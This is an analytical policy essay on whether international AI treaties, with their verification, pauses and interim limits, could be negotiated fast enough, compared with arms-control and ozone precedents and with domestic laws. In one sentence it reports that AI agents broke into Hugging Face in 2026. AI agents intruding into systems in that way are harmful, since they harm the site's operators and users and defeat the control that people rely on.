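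Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on its proposals within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre.

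The November draft is much stricter. Scher and colleagues want an agreement with no end date, possibly lasting decades. They suggest lifting the limits only when researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and broadly agree that their methods work. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. They admit they found little precedent for this requirement, which would certainly make leaving less attractive but might also discourage countries from joining.

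### Building verification before a treaty

There is good reason to doubt that verification would be ready in time if work on it starts only when governments sign an agreement. Most of the methods are unfinished, and chips will spread and algorithms will improve while engineers develop them.

Governments can start work on verification before they have a treaty. Scher and Thiergart list several projects that should begin early, including secure processors, computing facilities that both sides could trust, chip tracking and better protection against model theft. Many of these would help a government regulate its own companies even if talks failed. Harack argues that early research can make an agreement more likely by reducing its cost and the security risks of inspection. The scientists who designed the nuclear test ban's monitoring system started more than seventeen years before the treaty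 negotiations began. If early research made monitoring cheaper, it could also help an agreement last, since cost is one of the inputs that matter most in Gan's model.

Governments could also accept cruder checks at first. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who live beside a data centre and can examine everything in it need fewer sophisticated devices than inspectors who have to protect its secrets. How soon verification could be ready therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will tolerate. The chemical weapons talks suggest that they tolerate less once foreign inspections of their own sites become likely.

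China and the United States may each distrust a device that the other's engineers designed alone, so the two countries would probably have to do some of the early work together. Methods developed early could also be out of date by the time they were needed for a treaty.

As far as is publicly known, no two rival governments have tried these methods on each other's data centres. Nobody has shown that a tamper-proof casing would withstand tampering by a state's best engineers, with the chip in their own building and plenty of time. It is also unclear whether limits on connections would stop the newest training methods at full scale, or how often inspectors would mistake ordinary work for a violation. The United States and other countries ran trial inspections at chemical plants years before the Chemical Weapons Convention was finished. A similar trial at one data centre in each country could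 answer some of these questions, but it would not show how many chips were hidden elsewhere.

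## Testing the speed objection

Complaints that diplomacy is too slow for AI predate GPT-4. Defense One's *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* (2017) called the CCW one of the "slow, cumbersome diplomatic processes" that would have to move faster. After the CCW's parties again agreed only to continue their discussions, Fortune (2021) quoted Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots as saying that technology was starting to outpace the talks. Both complaints came from people who wanted a treaty sooner. The complaint is an objection to treaties only if governments could not move fast enough even if they tried, and few of the people who make it in public claim that they couldn't.

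Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, comes closer. He spent decades in arms control, and he told TIME in an interview (*Amandeep Singh Gill*) that the field's traditional toolkit "falls short" with AI. He suggests mixing binding and voluntary rules, and having scientists reassess the technology regularly so that governments can keep up.

### Interests that change during the talks

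Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a treaty could fail even if its rules were still up to date. Negotiators strike a bargain based on how their governments see AI at the time, but governments will probably change their minds several times during years of talks, as AI starts to affect jobs, elections or security. Each time, the subject may move to other ministries and eventually to heads of government, who have little reason to trust compromises that junior officials made for different purposes. Talks that began with deepfakes and copyright could end up about weapons. Leicht says something like this happened to the EU's AI Act, which started as a technical law on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important.

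Leicht's argument doesn't depend on any measure of AI progress, and better inspectors would not solve the problem it raises. But changing interests can also rescue a treaty. The chemical weapons negotiators worked from much the same list of articles from 1984 until the end of the Cold War, and they finished because Washington and Moscow had changed their positions. The EU also passed its AI Act. Leicht gives good reasons to expect upsets during long talks, but some of those upsets could help the talks succeed.

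Leicht expects agreements on AI to be narrow and to follow a shock, with leaders settling the details at hurried summits. Chatham House similarly thinks a lasting system may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. The United States and China announced their incident channel about two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and it covers very little. Leicht advises writing short proposals now, in parts that governments could adopt separately at a crisis meeting. That would reduce negotiating time, but the first big shock could be the disaster that a treaty was supposed to prevent.

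Others think speed matters less. United Nations University's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* reports a speech by Ji Weidong, a law professor in Shanghai, who pointed out that legal systems took decades to adjust to the Industrial Revolution. Patience makes sense when later laws can repair earlier harm, but not if the harm is a catastrophe within a few years.

### Slow governments and unwilling ones

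Slowness and lack of political will need different remedies, although critics often treat them as one problem. A better procedure helps only governments that want a treaty.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the delay would end if the most powerful governments wanted a result. Leicht's own example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States saw little need for more ships. The conference then opened on 12 November 1921, and five naval powers signed the treaty 86 days later. The United States also lacked the will when it rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, as did Russia when it objected to the word "negotiate" in November 2026, since negotiators in both cases already had much of the substance on paper. Destroying chemical weapons, however, really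 was slow. Russia needed 20 years and the United States 26, although both had accepted inspections and a deadline.

*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, concludes that a process like the UN's expert group on cyber security "cannot keep pace" with AI. The group first met in 2004 and produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015. But the problem looks more like disagreement than speed, because the next round of talks deadlocked over self-defence and humanitarian law. Governments would have disagreed about those however slowly software changed.

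Alexander Kmentt, who runs the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry, makes both complaints. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he contrasts the rapid development of AI weapons with "alarmingly slow progress" in the CCW. He also calls procedural barriers "excuses for political choices", and says that a few states promoted the CCW as the forum in 2016 knowing that its working method could block progress. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), Creutz likewise thinks that the governments concerned put military advantage and great-power status first.

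Slow negotiations can still make states less willing to agree. Delay gives armies time to buy autonomous weapons and plan around them, and Kmentt expects the weapons to be much harder to restrict once they are widespread. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* observes that few states will prohibit what they increasingly regard as the future of warfare. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in February 2026 that the talks risked becoming "disconnected from on-the-ground realities", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A government that might have accepted a limit in 2020 could refuse it in 2028, even if nobody had obstructed the negotiations. Wan and colleagues conclude that willing states should start now, before any army depends on these weapons.

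### "A treaty has no effect until it is in force"

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a treaty some legal effect before it enters into force. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 18, which bars signatories from defeating a treaty's object and purpose, also applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for others to do so. It requires much less than compliance with the treaty. If a treaty limited large training runs, a signatory could probably go on building data centres. A lawyer could argue that a run producing the system the treaty was meant to prevent would defeat its purpose, because nobody could undo the result, but no court has had to decide such a case.

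A signatory can end the duty by announcing that it will not join the treaty. The United States did this in May 2002 in a letter to the UN about the statute of the International Criminal Court, sixteen months after signing it. For a state that has ratified, the duty ends if entry into force is "unduly delayed". The convention sets no number of years, so a state that ratified the comprehensive test ban in the 1990s could argue that its duty has lapsed.

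#### Provisional application

Article 25 allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, if the treaty provides for it or they agree to it in some other way. The provisions they choose are binding. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion over its treatment of the oil company Yukos, under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

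Provisional application has worked for arms control. Parties to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe began applying it provisionally on 17 July 1992, almost four months before it entered into force. The treaty led to the verified elimination of more than 50,000 pieces of heavy military equipment, according to *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025). Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013, though under threat of air strikes. The longest case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

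A state can normally stop applying a treaty provisionally by telling the others that it does not intend to join. Domestic law also limits provisional application. Most of the 1948 trade rules applied only where they did not conflict with a country's existing laws. An American president could provisionally apply a treaty only as far as existing law allows, and ordering private companies to stop training AI models would probably need an act of Congress.

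#### Promises without a treaty

Governments can also restrain themselves without any legal duty. On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons overseas. Gorbachev answered with similar promises eight days later. Fella and his co-authors credit these initiatives with significant reductions, but say that confidence is hard to sustain without verification. American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, and the two countries had never agreed on a way to verify them.

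An unratified treaty can also serve as a political agreement. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979, but the Senate never approved it. The United States still kept broadly to its limits until November 1986, on condition that the Soviet Union did the same. Each side accused the other of violations during those years.

The moratoria on nuclear testing have lasted much longer, helped by a monitoring network that would detect all but the smallest explosions. Nothing comparable exists for AI training runs. Fella and colleagues suggest that political agreements may suit AI better than treaties because governments can revise them easily. However, a government could abandon such an agreement just as easily, and the other governments would have no legal claim against it.

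The premise is therefore false for governments that intend to comply. A government that suspects its rival of secretly training a forbidden model would still want verification, which most of these early effects do not provide. Provisional application is the exception, because states can apply the inspection provisions early, along with the rest of the treaty.

### "Nothing can shorten the process"

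#### Executive agreements

American presidents conclude most international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. Some of these executive agreements need a simple majority in both houses of Congress, and others need no vote at all. In May 1972, Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and, on the same day, an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which was an executive agreement that needed a simple majority in both houses. The Senate approved the treaty on 3 August. Congress did not finish with the interim agreement until late September, partly because Senator Henry Jackson wanted to add a demand for equal limits in future treaties. Both entered into force on 3 October, 130 days after signature, so using an executive agreement saved no time in this case.

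A 1961 law also prevents a president from committing the country to limit its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether an AI model or a data centre counts as an armament. A president can avoid the problem with a political deal, as Obama did with Iran in July 2015, but Trump left that deal less than three years later. Executive agreements help only when the president wants one, last longest when his successor supports it too, and don't speed up the other side.

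#### Security Council resolutions

The UN Security Council can bind every member state at once. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered all states to suppress the financing of terrorism. A 1999 treaty on the same subject had only four ratifications at the time.

Resolution 1540 followed a similar course with weapons. President George W. Bush proposed it to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. The Security Council adopted it unanimously seven months later, on 28 April 2004, and it became binding on all states that day. In between, the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan came to light. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control the materials for making them. States had six months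 to report on what they had done, and most missed the deadline. Governments have now spent more than twenty years carrying out the resolution. The committee that oversees the work began with a two-year mandate, which the Council has renewed repeatedly, most recently until November 2032.

A similar resolution could require all states to register large computing clusters or report serious AI incidents. It would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Resolution 1540 was easier for those five to accept because it targeted terrorists and did not restrict their own arsenals. Some other governments still complained that fifteen states were making law for the whole world. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according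 to The Indian Express.

#### The Montreal Protocol

States can also agree on a treaty once and then change its limits without ratifying each change. The best example is the treaties that protect the ozone layer. A 1985 framework convention contained hardly any specific obligations. Governments added them in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and aerosols, by 1998.

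Under Article 2 of the protocol, the parties can adjust the limits on any substance already listed. If they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

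| Change | Procedure | Agreed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End CFC use in rich countries by 2000 | Adjustment | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months |
| Add carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals | Amendment | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 25 months |
| Bring the CFC deadline forward to 1996 | Adjustment | 25 November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 months |
| Add methyl bromide and the first CFC substitutes | Amendment | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 19 months |
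| Add HFCs, a later group of substitutes | Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 26 months |

At a doubling time of 122 days, the 1990 adjustment took about two doublings to come into force, and the amendment from the same meeting took more than six. An AI treaty could use adjustments to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. Governments would need an amendment to restrict something the treaty did not mention, such as a kind of research.

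None of this could work unless the major powers joined and accepted that other countries might outvote them later. The ozone treaty's history makes that slightly less alarming, because its parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule has probably helped mainly by discouraging lone objectors. The original rule also required the majority to account for at least half of the world's use of the chemicals. An equivalent rule for AI chips would probably let the United States block any change by itself. That might persuade it to join, but would make the limits harder to tighten.

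CFC producers also had substitutes to sell. AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models, so they would resist each stricter limit more than the chemical industry did.

These shortcuts remove ratification votes or lone vetoes. They could cut a treaty's total time from many years to perhaps one or two if the United States and China both wanted it, but would save little time if either refused.

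### "AI will not wait"

Supporters of a pause reply that governments can change the pace of AI. If a treaty takes four years and AI's time horizon doubles every 122 days, the horizon would double twelve times, growing about 4,000-fold. If governments agreed after one year on a simple interim limit that made each doubling take twice as long, the horizon would double three times in the first year and four and a half times in the next three years, growing about 180-fold in total.

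Negotiators used an interim limit of this kind with Iran. On 24 November 2013, about six weeks after talks resumed in Geneva, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5% and to halt most other progress in its nuclear programme while the two sides worked on a full agreement. In return it got limited sanctions relief. International inspectors were already in the country and began checking the freeze in January 2014. The full agreement took until July 2015, but Iran's programme had hardly advanced in the meantime.

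But Iran was under heavy sanctions and was not racing the countries it was negotiating with. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* summarises the case against a pause, which is that even a feasible one would not last because the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed halt would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

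Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries don't need trust if they agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained, and that confidence would have to come from monitoring. Because monitoring is mostly unfinished, an early pause would have to rely on cruder checks, such as counting chips and stationing inspectors at data centres. In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to police if countries keep accumulating chips while it lasts.

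Private ownership is another difference from Iran, whose government ran its own centrifuges. Chatham House says private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI outside China's state-directed laboratories. Governments often lack the experts, computing power and legal authority to examine the companies' models independently. Before promising a pause to another country, a government would therefore need either a domestic law or the companies' cooperation.

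Neither the United States nor China showed much interest in limits in 2026. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Days earlier, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU had called for mandatory testing and asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards and verify compliance, but neither the United States nor China signed. The Tribune thinks China is happy to talk about stewardship while conceding nothing on capability. CIGI reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel had also refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain earlier that year.

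Nobody has to take AI's pace as fixed, but slowing it would first require an agreement between the same two rivals. The argument for slowing it is not quite circular, because an interim limit could be much shorter and simpler than a treaty. Both governments would still have to give up something that each now says it wants to keep.

### "So do something else"

The alternatives to a treaty also take time. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants the United States to test advanced models and block dangerous ones, much as it certifies aircraft. But he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses.

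The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious binding AI law so far. The National Law Review reported that a postponement to the Act's timetable took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and governments agree on its content | 2 years, 7 months |
| 1 August 2024 | The law enters into force | 3 years, 3 months |
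| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3 years, 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 4 years, 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years, 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | The first rules on high-risk uses apply | 6 years, 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | The remaining high-risk rules apply | 7 years, 3 months |

EU governments formally adopted the AI Act in May 2024, just over three years after the proposal. Eight of the ten treaties took less time to negotiate, even though the EU had advantages that treaty negotiators lack, including permanent institutions, majority voting and courts. The EU needed some of the extra time because ChatGPT appeared halfway through, in November 2022, and the original proposal had no specific rules for such models.

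Smaller laws can be much quicker. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It became law in under a year partly because it required disclosure and did not limit what companies could build. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

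Voluntary commitments are the fastest option. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The heads of four of them had met the vice president there eleven weeks earlier. In late September 2026, companies pledged internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. Trump called these promises "morally binding". A company that breaks such a promise may embarrass itself, but the promise sets no penalty. Gill, who favours mixing voluntary and binding rules, warns that accountability suffers if every commitment is voluntary.

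Willing countries could also restrict access to their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want EU members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI products that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. This would put pressure on American and Chinese companies without waiting for a treaty or for either government to act. Each country would still have to pass its own rules, and those rules would not cover models that companies use only internally.

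None of these measures would let the United States or China confirm that the other was restraining its developers. The Indian Express article proposes international verification only for the most capable systems, leaving the rest to national laws and incident reporting. It adds that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models that anyone can download, so rules covering only Western developers would not reach them.
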